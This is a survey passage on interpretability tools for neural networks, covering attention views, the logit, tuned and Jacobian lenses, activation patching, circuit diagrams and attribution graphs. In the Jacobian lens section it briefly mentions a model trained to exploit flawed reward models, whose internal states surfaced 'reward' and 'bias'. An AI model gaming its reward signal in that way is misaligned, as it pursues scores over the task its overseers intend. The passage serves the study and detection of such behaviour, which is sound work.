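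Yan and colleagues also compared maps across layers. For the everyday concepts, UMAP showed one dense group in the early layers, two large groups in the middle layers and a more unified arrangement towards the end. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model moves from general representations to specialised ones and then combines them. The evidence is weak because it relies on gaps between clusters in separate UMAP maps, and those gaps may be artefacts. Their own Ball Mapper graphs showed a larger number of small clusters in the middle layers.

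The approach also depends on accurate labels. If a feature responds to food but is mislabeled, the search will miss it. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They illustrate the tool with their own examples and report no user study, so it is unknown whether the second view stops people from misreading the first.

Other tools show all the points instead of a selection. WizMap and Embedding Atlas are general-purpose viewers that can display millions of points in a web browser, whether the points represent documents, images or features. Both label regions of the map automatically. In WizMap, the labels become more specific as the reader zooms in. Embedding Atlas links the map to charts and tables, so a reader can select a region and inspect the items in it. Zooming in separates points that overlap on the screen, but it can't recover distances that the projection has lost.

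## Grids of tokens and layers: attention views, the logit lens and patching

Every state inside a transformer belongs to a particular token and comes from a particular layer. Unlike a point's position on a UMAP map, these two coordinates have exact meanings. Researchers use them as the axes of grids, or arrange many small pictures by layer. They began with attention, the step that moves information between tokens.

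### Drawing attention

Each attention step contains several heads, which work in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at every position by learned matrices to produce a query q and a key k. The weight that position i gives to position j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over every position that i can attend to. In GPT-2 these are position i and those before it, while BERT also includes later ones. If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and this average determines what the head adds to the residual stream.

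The best-known viewer is BertViz, which Vig (2019) presented in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*. Its head view prints the text twice, in two columns, and draws a line from each token to the tokens it attends to, with heavier lines for larger weights. In one GPT-2 head, every word connects to the word before it. In another, after "The doctor asked the nurse a question", "She" connects strongly to "nurse" and "He" more to "doctor", which points to a possible source of gender bias. Many lines also run to the first token of the text. Vig thinks these probably carry no meaning, but a newcomer could easily mistake them for the most important links.

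The model view shows each head's attention pattern as a thumbnail, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. BERT-Large has 24 layers of 16 heads, so one input produces 384 patterns. The thumbnails are too small to read word by word, but a head that links two sentences to each other is recognizable by its cross-hatched pattern. A third view breaks each attention weight down into the individual numbers in the query and key.

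These views all show one input at a time, so a reader can't tell whether a head behaves the same way on other text. In *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) took the queries and keys from 200 sentences, about 10,000 points per head, and placed them on one map using t-SNE, UMAP or PCA. They wanted each query to appear near the keys it gives large weights to. Adding the same vector to every key changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, so the weights stay the same. Multiplying the queries by a constant and dividing the keys by it also leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers used these two adjustments to bring the queries and keys closer together. Afterwards, the average correlation between distance and the query-key product was −0.94 for BERT and −0.79 for GPT-2.

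AttentionViz shows the query and key maps for all 144 heads of a model in one grid. In some BERT heads, the tokens form a spiral that runs inward from the start of the sentence to the end. Yeh and colleagues examined one of these heads and found that it attends mainly to the next token. In heads where queries and keys overlap heavily, tokens attend to themselves and to other copies of the same word. In an image transformer, one head arranged patches by hue and another by brightness.

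These correlations seem to describe the full vectors, and flattening those vectors onto a screen adds the distortions of any t-SNE or UMAP map. A query can also appear beside a key from a different sentence, although the two never interact. Yeh and colleagues therefore checked their findings against the lines for single sentences. They evaluated the tool through examples and interviews with a few experts, and did not measure whether it helped people predict a head's behaviour.

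### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Readers can easily conclude from a heatmap of attention weights that the darkest words caused the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether that conclusion is justified, mainly using models that read text in sequence with a recurrent network and then apply a single attention layer.

They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, and the change in output when the word is removed. On the tasks with two possible answers, the average rank correlation with the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They then changed the attention weights while holding the rest of the network fixed. In one negative film review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste", but a program found very different weights that highlighted "was"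 and produced essentially the same prediction. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. On the text classification datasets, they could often find weights that were almost as different as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. But for patients whom the network classified as diabetic, a few words were decisive, and changing the weights did change the answer.

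Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the comparison with other importance measures but objected to the altered weights, because no trained network had produced them. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text. A film review of 179 words has 179 weights but only one output number, so, unsurprisingly, many combinations of weights give the same result.

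In their own experiments, they first forced all the attention weights to be equal. This barely lowered performance on two news datasets, so the attention layer was hardly needed there and those datasets can't settle the question. For the other datasets, they trained a whole new network to imitate the original's predictions while using different weights. It succeeded, though its weights differed less from the original's than those found by the separate searches.

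They then gave each set of weights to a simpler model that sees every word without its context. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this model too. The scores below are F1, where 1 is perfect:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences from film reviews | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
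| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped more than the imitations on three of the four datasets, so they carry information about which words matter. This doesn't show that the network reached its answer because of those words, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that researchers looking for one true explanation in the weights should hesitate.

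Later papers narrowed the dispute but did not end it. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that very different weights could be a second valid explanation or a misleading one, and that nobody can tell which without knowing what explanations are plausible for the dataset. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the imitation method failed to produce different weights in two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention may be easier to manipulate in simple classification tasks than in other tasks.

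Jain and Wallace's most useful result for people visualizing attention may come from a simpler network, in which each word's vector depends on that word alone. There the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. In a recurrent network, the vector at "waste" can also contain information about every other word, so a large weight at that position doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself mattered. The same is true of a transformer after its first layer. A line in BertViz accurately shows which position a head took information from, but not what the information was or whether the output depended on it.

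### Reading a logit lens grid

The logit lens shows something about the content of a state. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. A transformer normally converts only its last state into token probabilities, but the same conversion works on any earlier state h:

p = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the state as the model does before its output. The matrix U turns a state into a score for each token, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, using the same exponentials as the attention formula.

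The original grid shows GPT-2's top prediction for the next token at each position and layer, using part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input. The input tokens run along the bottom, the correct next tokens along the top, and the layers along the vertical axis. In the column for "We train GPT-3, an aut", the prediction at an earlier layer is "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor". Later layers give the correct "oregressive". In the column for "model with 175", the prediction changes from "million" to a comma, although the text continues with "billion".

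An outline marks every cell whose guess matches the model's final guess, so the comma is outlined even though it is wrong. An asterisk marks the columns where the final guess is correct. The colour of a cell shows the raw score of its top guess. A high raw score doesn't guarantee a high probability, because other tokens may also have high scores.

When a sentence about the word "plasma" began to repeat itself, "plasma" became the top guess only in the last few layers, though the model must have kept some record of the word to copy it. A second version of the grid therefore colours each cell by the rank of the model's final answer at that layer.

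### Why early layers look like noise

The lens leaves out the updates that later layers will add to the residual stream. If those layers add much the same vector on every input, U can't decode an early state properly without that vector. The directions that represent each concept may also change from layer to layer. As nostalgebraist points out, a network could rotate its states at every layer and still compute the same outputs, but the lens would show nonsense. A state can therefore contain useful information even when its cell shows nonsense.

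Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) measured these problems in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable guesses before layer 21, even in a version adapted to that model. For two other models, the top guess in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. Their remedy, the tuned lens, corrects each state before reading it:

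p = softmax(U · norm(Ah + b))

Each layer has its own matrix A, which translates that layer's directions into those of the final layer, and its own vector b, which stands in for the average missing update. Training adjusts A and b to bring p as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The resulting next-token predictions were better than the logit lens's and no longer strongly favoured certain tokens.

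Because the tuned lens learns to predict the final answer, however, it may skip the model's intermediate steps. Suppose a prompt asks for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, and a reader wants to see whether "France" appears before "euro". The lens may show "euro" at a layer where the model has computed only "France". Belrose and colleagues found that the directions with the most influence on the lens also tended to influence the model. This shows that the lens relies on relevant information, but the lens could still skip a step.

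### What the Jacobian lens revealed

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported this kind of skipping in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found the tuned lens less useful than the plain logit lens for seeing intermediate steps. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, measures what a state tends to cause. For each layer, they compute how a small change in the state h at position t would change the final-layer state at the same or a later position t′, then average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

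J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

p = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

The top words in a cell are therefore those that the state would make the model more likely to write, on average, now or later. If J left every vector unchanged, this method would be the same as the logit lens. The two methods agree closely in the last few layers.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting after being told to work out 3² − 2 in its head. At one position in the copied text, the top words went from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine", then "seven", and finally the next piece of the sentence in the last layers. None of the arithmetic appeared in the output. In a model trained to get high scores from flawed reward models, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias".

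Gurnee and colleagues changed such words to test whether they affected Claude's answers. They asked Claude to think of a sport and name it, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, Claude answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new word into the top five outputs in 88% of trials.

This is good evidence that the directions affect what Claude reports. But the lens selects them for their average effect on output, so some effect was expected. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the basic lens shows only concepts that fit in a single token. A small set of these word directions accounts for at most 10% of a state's variance, so the grid leaves out most of the state even when every cell contains a sensible word.

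### Patching one cell

Activation patching also changes a state, but it replaces the whole vector at one cell. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate it on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with three runs:

1. The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and predicts "Paris". The program saves its activations.
2. The model reads "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts "Rome".
3. The model reads the Colosseum prompt again. At layer 20, the program replaces the state at "um", the last token of "Colosseum", with the saved state from "Tower". The remaining layers run as usual, and the model predicts "Paris".

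Before the patch, the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third in the "Tower" cell. That reading suggests what the state contains but can't show whether the model uses it. The third run shows that replacing the state is enough to change the answer. The lens might also show "Paris" in a cell where patching has no effect, or apparent nonsense in an early-layer cell where patching changes the answer completely.

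### From one patch to a heatmap

A sweep repeats the third run for every position and layer. To colour the cells, researchers can compute the difference D between the model's scores for "Paris" and "Rome", and then the share of the gap that each patch closes:

(D_patched − D_Colosseum) / (D_Eiffel − D_Colosseum)

Suppose D is −4 for the Colosseum prompt, 6 for the Eiffel prompt and 4 after a patch. The patch closes 8 points of the 10-point gap between the prompts, so its cell gets a value of 0.8 and a bright colour.

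Some cells in the heatmap have the same value whatever the model has learned. Both prompts begin with "The", and a token's state can't depend on later tokens, so the two states at "The" are identical and every patch there scores 0. The prediction depends only on the last token's state after the last layer, so replacing that state always scores 1. The informative part of the heatmap shows the layers at which the bright cells move from the name of the landmark to the final "of".

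A bright cell shows that replacing the state there shifts the answer for this pair of prompts, but the information may also be stored elsewhere, and the same cell may not matter for another landmark. Patching copies the whole state, so it can't show whether the shift came from information about "Paris", "France" or "Eiffel Tower". Ten bright cells in a row may reflect one piece of information carried up the residual stream rather than ten steps of computation.

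Dim cells are just as easy to misread. The answer to both prompts is a city, so the states that represent this may be nearly the same in both runs, and swapping them changes little even though the output depends on them. A cell can also be dim because the model holds the same information elsewhere. Researchers have to repeat the sweep on many pairs of prompts to make a general claim.

### How the grids grow

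A logit lens grid has one cell for every token at every layer. For Llama-3.1-405B, which has 126 layers, a 20-token prompt needs 2,520 cells and a 1,000-token prompt needs 126,000. In a full patching sweep, each cell requires its own run of the model, so at one second per run the longer prompt would take 35 hours. The number of attention weights grows faster, with the square of the prompt length, because every token can attend to every other. BERT-Large produces 153,600 weights for 20 tokens and 96 million for 500.

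Designers usually shorten these grids by leaving out layers. The original logit lens grid skips every other layer, and Gurnee and colleagues report results for 25 evenly spaced layers. PatchLens fits 8 to 12 on the screen and lets readers collapse the rest. Leaving out layers works well when predictions change gradually, but a grid that draws every tenth of 126 layers would probably miss a word like "nine" if it was the top prediction in only three of them.

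## Circuit diagrams drawn from a network's weights

A patching heatmap shows where replacing a state changes the answer, but it doesn't show how the network computed that state. To find out, researchers can examine the weights that connect each unit to earlier ones. The weights stay the same after training, so a diagram of them applies to every input.

In 2020 and 2021, a team at OpenAI and its collaborators published such diagrams in the Circuits articles, a series in the online journal Distill. Most of the articles concern GoogLeNet, which they call InceptionV1. The opening article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), defines a circuit as a set of features, often single units, together with the weights between them.

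Researchers had long published pictures of the weights in a network's first layer. These weights are easy to read because they connect to the image's red, green and blue values. A weight in a later layer connects two units, so it means little until the reader knows what both units detect.

### Reading the car detector

A unit in a convolutional layer computes its activation at position p from the activations around p in the previous layer:

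a(p) = ReLU(Σ w꜀(d) x꜀(p + d) + b)

Here x꜀ is the activation of input channel c, d is an offset such as "two steps up", and b is a constant. The sum runs over all channels and offsets. For each input channel, the weights form a small grid with one cell per offset, often five by five. The middle cell holds the weight for position p itself, and the top row holds the weights for positions above it.

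Colour shows the sign of each weight. Typically, red cells are positive, so a response from the input unit at that offset excites the later unit, and blue cells are negative, so a response there inhibits it. Pale cells have little effect.

One unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars. Its diagram shows it next to three units from the previous layer, which detect windows, car bodies and wheels, with a grid of weights for each connection. The strong positive weights are at the top of the window grid and at the bottom of the wheel grid, so the unit responds to windows above wheels.

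A simplified example with invented numbers shows why position matters. Suppose the unit's weights for windows are 2 above the centre and −1 below it, and its weights for wheels are −1 above and 2 below. If the window and wheel detectors both have an activation of 3, the sum for an upright car is 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12. For an upside-down car, it is −1 × 3 + −1 × 3 = −6, which the ReLU turns into 0. A plain list of the unit's inputs would be the same in both cases.

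In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping it in a dedicated unit. Olah and colleagues cite this as an example of superposition.

Other circuits have more regular patterns. An early layer contains a family of curve detectors, each of which responds most strongly to curves at a different orientation. They take much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. When an earlier and a later detector respond to similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, because the later detector responds to a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative. The pattern rotates with the later detector's orientation.

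A larger circuit in InceptionV1 recognises dog heads. Over three layers, it keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and right, and each pathway inhibits the other. Later units respond to both directions. Olah and colleagues were surprised by this, because the network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Pictures of the individual units would not have shown that the two pathways inhibit each other.

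### Testing a circuit by changing it

Readers can use a circuit diagram to predict what will happen if someone edits the weights. In the conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This result supports the account of separate pathways better than an image of the unit could.

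The team also tested its account of curve detection by using a short program to hand-set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers. These units behaved much like the network's own curve detectors, so the account is detailed enough to build a working detector. But Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights in the original detectors, and that their evidence doesn't rule out rare responses to things other than curves.

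These tests check claims about the network, not how well readers understand the diagram. *Zoom In* argues that researchers should try to falsify claims about circuits, as natural scientists do with claims about an organism, and presents this as an alternative to benchmarks and user studies. That is a good standard for faithfulness, but it doesn't establish whether someone who sees only the finished diagram could predict the effect of an edit to the network, and the article reports no experiment on that.

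### Labels, expanded weights and factors

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain how the team made its diagrams. Their basic technique is to put a synthesised image of each unit beside its weights. They compare this to working out what a compiled program does, where an engineer has to invent names for the stored values. The images serve as automatic names, so a misleading image can make a reader misunderstand a connection even when the weights in the diagram are exact.

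A unit with many inputs needs many grids. One alternative is to combine all the inputs at each offset and synthesise a single image from them. For the car detector, this gives one grid of pictures, with windows above wheels. The method is compact but works badly when the unit responds to several different things in the same place.

Sometimes the connection between neighbouring layers is less informative than the connection across two or more. InceptionV1 has narrow "bottleneck" layers that squeeze many channels into a few, and their units are often polysemantic. Voss and colleagues skip over such layers by multiplying the weights on either side:

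W_expanded = W₂W₁

The result, called expanded weights, estimates how units in the first layer affect units in the third. It can also reveal a simpler pattern in a unit's inputs. For example, one unit takes its strongest inputs from five detectors that distinguish black and white from colour, and the expanded weights show that these inputs together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

The multiplication leaves out the ReLU between the layers, so the diagram can omit a real connection. Suppose x and y measure the amount of fine texture on the left and right of a point. One unit computes ReLU(x − y) and another computes ReLU(y − x). A boundary detector adds their outputs, so it responds whenever the texture differs between the sides. Its expanded weights from x and y are both 1 − 1 = 0, so the diagram shows no connection. But the detector's activation is 2 both when x = 3 and y = 1 and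 when x = 1 and y = 3, and raising x would increase it in the first case and reduce it in the second.

Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in a boundary detector in InceptionV1. They suggest also computing one unit's effect on the other for particular images, or the largest effect it can have. Readers can't tell from the expanded weights alone when they need such a check.

The number of weights is a further obstacle. A unit with a five-by-five window and 500 input channels has 12,500 weights. Matrix factorisation summarises them by arranging them in a table W, with 25 rows for the offsets and 500 columns for the channels, and approximating it as

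W ≈ SC

S has one row per offset and three columns, and C has three rows and one column per channel. Each of the three factors is a group of channels that the unit uses in a similar spatial pattern. The program draws the three columns of S as the red, green and blue parts of one small picture, so each colour stands for a group of channels and red no longer means excitation.

These pictures are quick to make and let a researcher compare many units at a glance. For example, they show horizontal bands in the last few layers of networks that average over all positions after their last convolutional layer.

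Factorisation can also simplify a whole family of units. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps the network find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes one such detector in which most inputs fall into two groups with opposite preferences for left and right. Voss and colleagues found that two factors, one for fine texture and one for smoothness, explain much of the input to six of these detectors. The detectors differ in how they arrange the two factors in space.

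Like a unit, a factor may mix several meanings. The ReLU acts on units, not factors, so a diagram of factors is harder to connect to what the network does next. If a researcher factorises each unit separately, the groups differ from unit to unit and do not form a single picture of the network.

### Summit's graphs of whole classes

A researcher drawing a circuit diagram by hand has to choose which units to include. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) automates this choice for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It draws one graph of InceptionV1 for each class, based on all of that class's training images.

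For each image, the program records the highest activation of every channel in a layer. It selects channels from the strongest down until they account for 3% of the layer's total. It then counts how many images in the class each channel was selected for.

To measure connections, the program similarly computes each input channel's separate contribution to a later channel and takes the highest value anywhere in the image. It keeps the five inputs with the highest values and counts how often each connection is among them across the class. Unlike a plain weight diagram, the result depends on the images as well as the weights.

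The full graph has thousands of channels and hundreds of thousands of connections. To shrink it, Summit scores the channels with a version of PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages, and draws only the top channels in each layer. A channel scores highly if it is often strongly active on the class and has strong connections to other high-scoring channels.

The display places the last layer at the top and the first at the bottom. Each channel appears as a synthesised image, which is larger if the channel was selected for more images in the class. Thicker lines mean more frequent connections. Hovering over a channel shows ten image patches that activate it strongly, and a slider hides less important channels. Computing the graphs for all 1,000 classes took less than a day on a workstation with eight graphics processors.

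The graph for "tench", a freshwater fish, contained many detectors for fingers, hands and people. Hohman and colleagues checked the training photographs and found that most show a person holding the fish. The graph for the lionfish, which people seldom hold because it is venomous, contained no person detectors. They also found five channels that responded strongly whatever the image showed, including one that detected the image's frame. They removed these channels and recomputed every graph.

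Hohman and colleagues conclude that the network uses the people in photographs of tench to recognise the fish. Summit's graph alone doesn't establish this, because it connects channels to one another without measuring their effect on the score for "tench". Person detectors would be active on these photographs whether or not they raised that score. Covering the hands in the photographs would test the conclusion directly.

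Counting also hides whether paths occur together. If half the images in a class use one path and half use another, the graph shows both. Summit also ranks inputs by their highest contribution, so inhibitory connections will rarely appear, and it would probably not show the competition between the left-facing and right-facing pathways.

The paper evaluates Summit only through such examples, which the developers found themselves. They showed the tool to researchers in industry and government laboratories and discussed long-term studies with them, but the paper reports no user study. It therefore gives no evidence that other people would reach correct conclusions with Summit, or do so faster than by browsing the training photographs.

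### Units with several meanings and the cost of each circuit

Circuit diagrams are hardest to read when units are polysemantic. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The diagram can't show which of the 25 the network uses.

Sparse autoencoders are a possible remedy. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies them to the middle layers of the network, where superposition seems common, and analyses circuits among the resulting features. It describes features that progress from animal parts in specific positions to animal parts in general and then to specific animals.

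The other main obstacle is the manual work. By 2020, after thousands of hours of study, Olah's team said it understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of the units in the early layers. Olah added that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network, and listed very large models as an open problem.

Voss and colleagues generally draw only the largest weights, so even their finished diagrams leave out most connections. They don't know how much the many small weights matter, but polysemantic units lead them to suspect that these weights could be important.

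### Why the diagrams don't carry over to transformers

In a convolutional network, the weight from a wheel detector two steps below is the same in every photograph. A transformer has fixed weights too, but attention decides how much information moves between positions. If xⱼ is the vector that a head reads at position j, the head adds

αᵢⱼMxⱼ

to the residual stream at position i. Training fixes the matrix M, but the model computes the attention weight αᵢⱼ from the text. Suppose M turns a feature of strength 1 into a contribution of 2. With an attention weight of 0.9, the head adds 1.8, but with a weight of 0.05 it adds only 0.1. A diagram of M shows what the head would copy from a position, and the reader still needs to know whether it attends there.

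The residual stream adds many more connections, because each layer can read what any earlier layer wrote. Polysemantic units also complicate these diagrams. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calls weights the most natural basis for a description that holds in every context, but explains that a neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on the context.

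Researchers can instead train a model whose weights are easier to draw. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed every part that the model didn't need for a given simple task. For one task, closing a quoted string in code, the remaining circuit was small enough to draw in full.

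Neuronpedia hosts a viewer for one of these models, which was trained on Python code. The viewer places an MLP neuron in the middle, draws the residual-stream channels as vertical lines, and shows the connected neurons at the sides with automated labels. It covers only the MLP layers, so it avoids the problem of attention. Neuronpedia warns that the work is not yet fully validated.

Sparse models are less capable than ordinary ones and inefficient to train. It is also unclear how much their circuits reveal about ordinary models. Gao and colleagues have preliminary results from "bridges" that translate between a sparse model's activations and an ordinary model's. Researchers can also draw circuits for an ordinary transformer by fixing the prompt, which fixes the attention weights, and showing only the connections active on that prompt.

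## Attribution graphs and the browsers for reading them

An attribution graph is a circuit diagram for a single prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, and its links show how strongly each feature drives later features and the model's next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) explains how to build one, using a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

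### A stand-in for the model

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. Like an ordinary transcoder, it imitates the MLP layers with sparsely active features, but each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one. A feature reads the residual stream x at its layer and computes its activation:

a = JumpReLU(e · x)

Here e is the direction the feature responds to, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer L adds up the contributions of all the features in that layer and earlier ones:

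ŷ_L = Σ aᵢ dᵢ,L

The vector dᵢ,L is the direction that feature i writes at layer L.

Cross-layer transcoders make graphs shorter because models often repeat the same step in many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaced them with features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less faithful. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features alternately strengthened each other, which the shorter one does not show.

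The stand-in only roughly reproduces the original model's behavior. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the small model with their largest transcoder, the stand-in's top prediction matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. They had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.

For each prompt, the program therefore makes two corrections. First, it calculates the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate, and adds it to the estimate as a constant. These constants appear in the graph as error nodes, which feed into later nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. Second, it fixes the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values the original model computed for this prompt. These corrections guarantee that the stand-in gives exactly the same output as the original, so the matching output is not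 evidence that the two work in the same way.

### Computing a link

The graph has four kinds of node: input tokens, active features, error nodes and possible output tokens. Each feature node belongs to one token position, so a feature that is active on three tokens has three nodes. The link from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the effect of one unit of it on the target's input. To find w, the program follows everything the source writes to the target:

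w(s→t) = Σ eₜ · (J_L dₛ,L)

The sum runs over the layers at which the source writes before the target reads. The matrix J_L maps a vector from the source's position at layer L to the target's position and layer, along the residual stream and through the fixed attention heads. It skips all the MLPs, so w measures only direct effects, not those that pass through other features.

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the input of a "say Austin" feature. The link between them then has a value of 2. If the only other links into "say Austin" are 1.5 and −0.5, its total input is 3. The links add up exactly because the program holds constant everything that would make their effects interact.

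### Pruning on a toy graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. To decide which parts to keep, the program estimates each node's total influence on the output, including its influence through other nodes. It replaces every link with its absolute value and divides the links into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting table A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A² gives the strength of all the two-step paths, A³ gives the strength of all the three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

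B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The row of B for an output token contains every node's influence on that token. If the graph has several output tokens, the program averages their rows, weighted by probability.

In an invented graph, the only output, "Austin", receives a link of 5 from a "Texas" feature, 3 from a "say a capital" feature and −2 from a "place names" feature. After normalisation, these become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The "Texas" feature receives 19 from the token "Dallas" and 1 from the token "capital", which become 0.95 and 0.05. The "say a capital" feature gets all its input from the token "capital", and the "place names" feature gets all its input from an error node.

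"Dallas" affects the output only through "Texas", so its influence is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. The token "capital" has two paths, so its influence is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.325. The program ranks the nodes and adds up their influence from the top:

| Node | Influence on "Austin" | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 0.5 | 25% |
| "Dallas" token | 0.475 | 49% |
| "capital" token | 0.325 | 65% |
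| "say a capital" feature | 0.3 | 80% |
| "place names" feature | 0.2 | 90% |
| Error node | 0.2 | 100% |

With the default threshold of 0.8, the program keeps the first four nodes and removes the other two. It then recalculates the influences in the smaller graph and scores each link by multiplying its normalised strength by the influence of the node it points to. The default threshold for links is 0.98, so the program removes the link from "capital" to "Texas", which accounts for only 1.6% of the total score. This leaves two chains, one from "Dallas" through "Texas" and one from "capital" through "say a capital". The reader can no longer see that a third feature had a negative effect on "Austin".

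Ameisen and colleagues chose their pruning thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret, and they call the thresholds arbitrary. The defaults typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of links by a factor of about 500. For one prompt about an acronym, a node threshold of 0.8 left 55 nodes, and a threshold of 0.95 left 236. Their completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for, was 0.70 for the smaller graph and 0.87 for the larger one.

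### Four panels for one graph

Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so Ameisen and colleagues built a browser that lets people explore it one node at a time. The browser uses the same two axes as a logit lens grid, with the prompt's tokens along the bottom and the layers above them.

The *circuit-tracer* interface has four panels (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). The first shows the whole graph and has a control for pruning it further. When the reader clicks on a node, the second lists the nodes that contribute most to it and the nodes it contributes most to. The third is the dashboard for that node's feature, where the reader can also write a label. The fourth starts empty and shows only the nodes the reader pins and the links between them.

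Readers trace a circuit mainly through the list in the second panel, which puts the strongest inputs at the top. A reader who wants to know what drives a "say Austin" feature can start there instead of following one line among thousands. The reader can click on an input, look at its dashboard, pin it and repeat the process from there. The browser stores the pinned nodes and labels in the page's web address, so readers can share an annotated circuit with a link.

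Readers can also merge several pinned nodes into a supernode, which the browser draws as one named box. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from a prompt that asks for an acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in a different spelling or context. Merging them loses little here because only the word's first letter matters and all three features drive the same later nodes. It would lose more on a prompt about spelling.

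The feature groups, or supernodes, depend on judgement. The team tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed another way to reduce the manual work. The team also put some polysemantic features into supernodes. For example, one feature in a "Michael Jordan" supernode responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the basketball player. The team did not measure how coherent their supernodes are, and they leave readers to check this.

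Labels can be wrong too, even when experts write them. The team could plot each feature's activation on prompts such as "36+59=" for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots revealed many mistakes in labels based on ordinary text examples. For instance, the team had mislabeled a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. Most subjects don't allow such a complete check, so similar mistakes in other graphs may go unnoticed.

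### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

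The raw graph isn't enough to settle this because its nodes have no names, so the researchers first read the dashboards and grouped the features. One group responds to the word "capital". Another makes the names of capitals more likely as the next word, so they named that group "say a capital". They formed other groups for Dallas, for Texas and for saying "Austin". They then drew a much smaller diagram with a box for each group and an arrow for each important link.

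The diagram has two main routes to "say Austin". One runs from "Dallas" through "Texas", and the other runs from "capital" through "say a capital". A shortcut also runs from "Dallas" to the answer, so the model appears to use both step-by-step reasoning and a more direct association.

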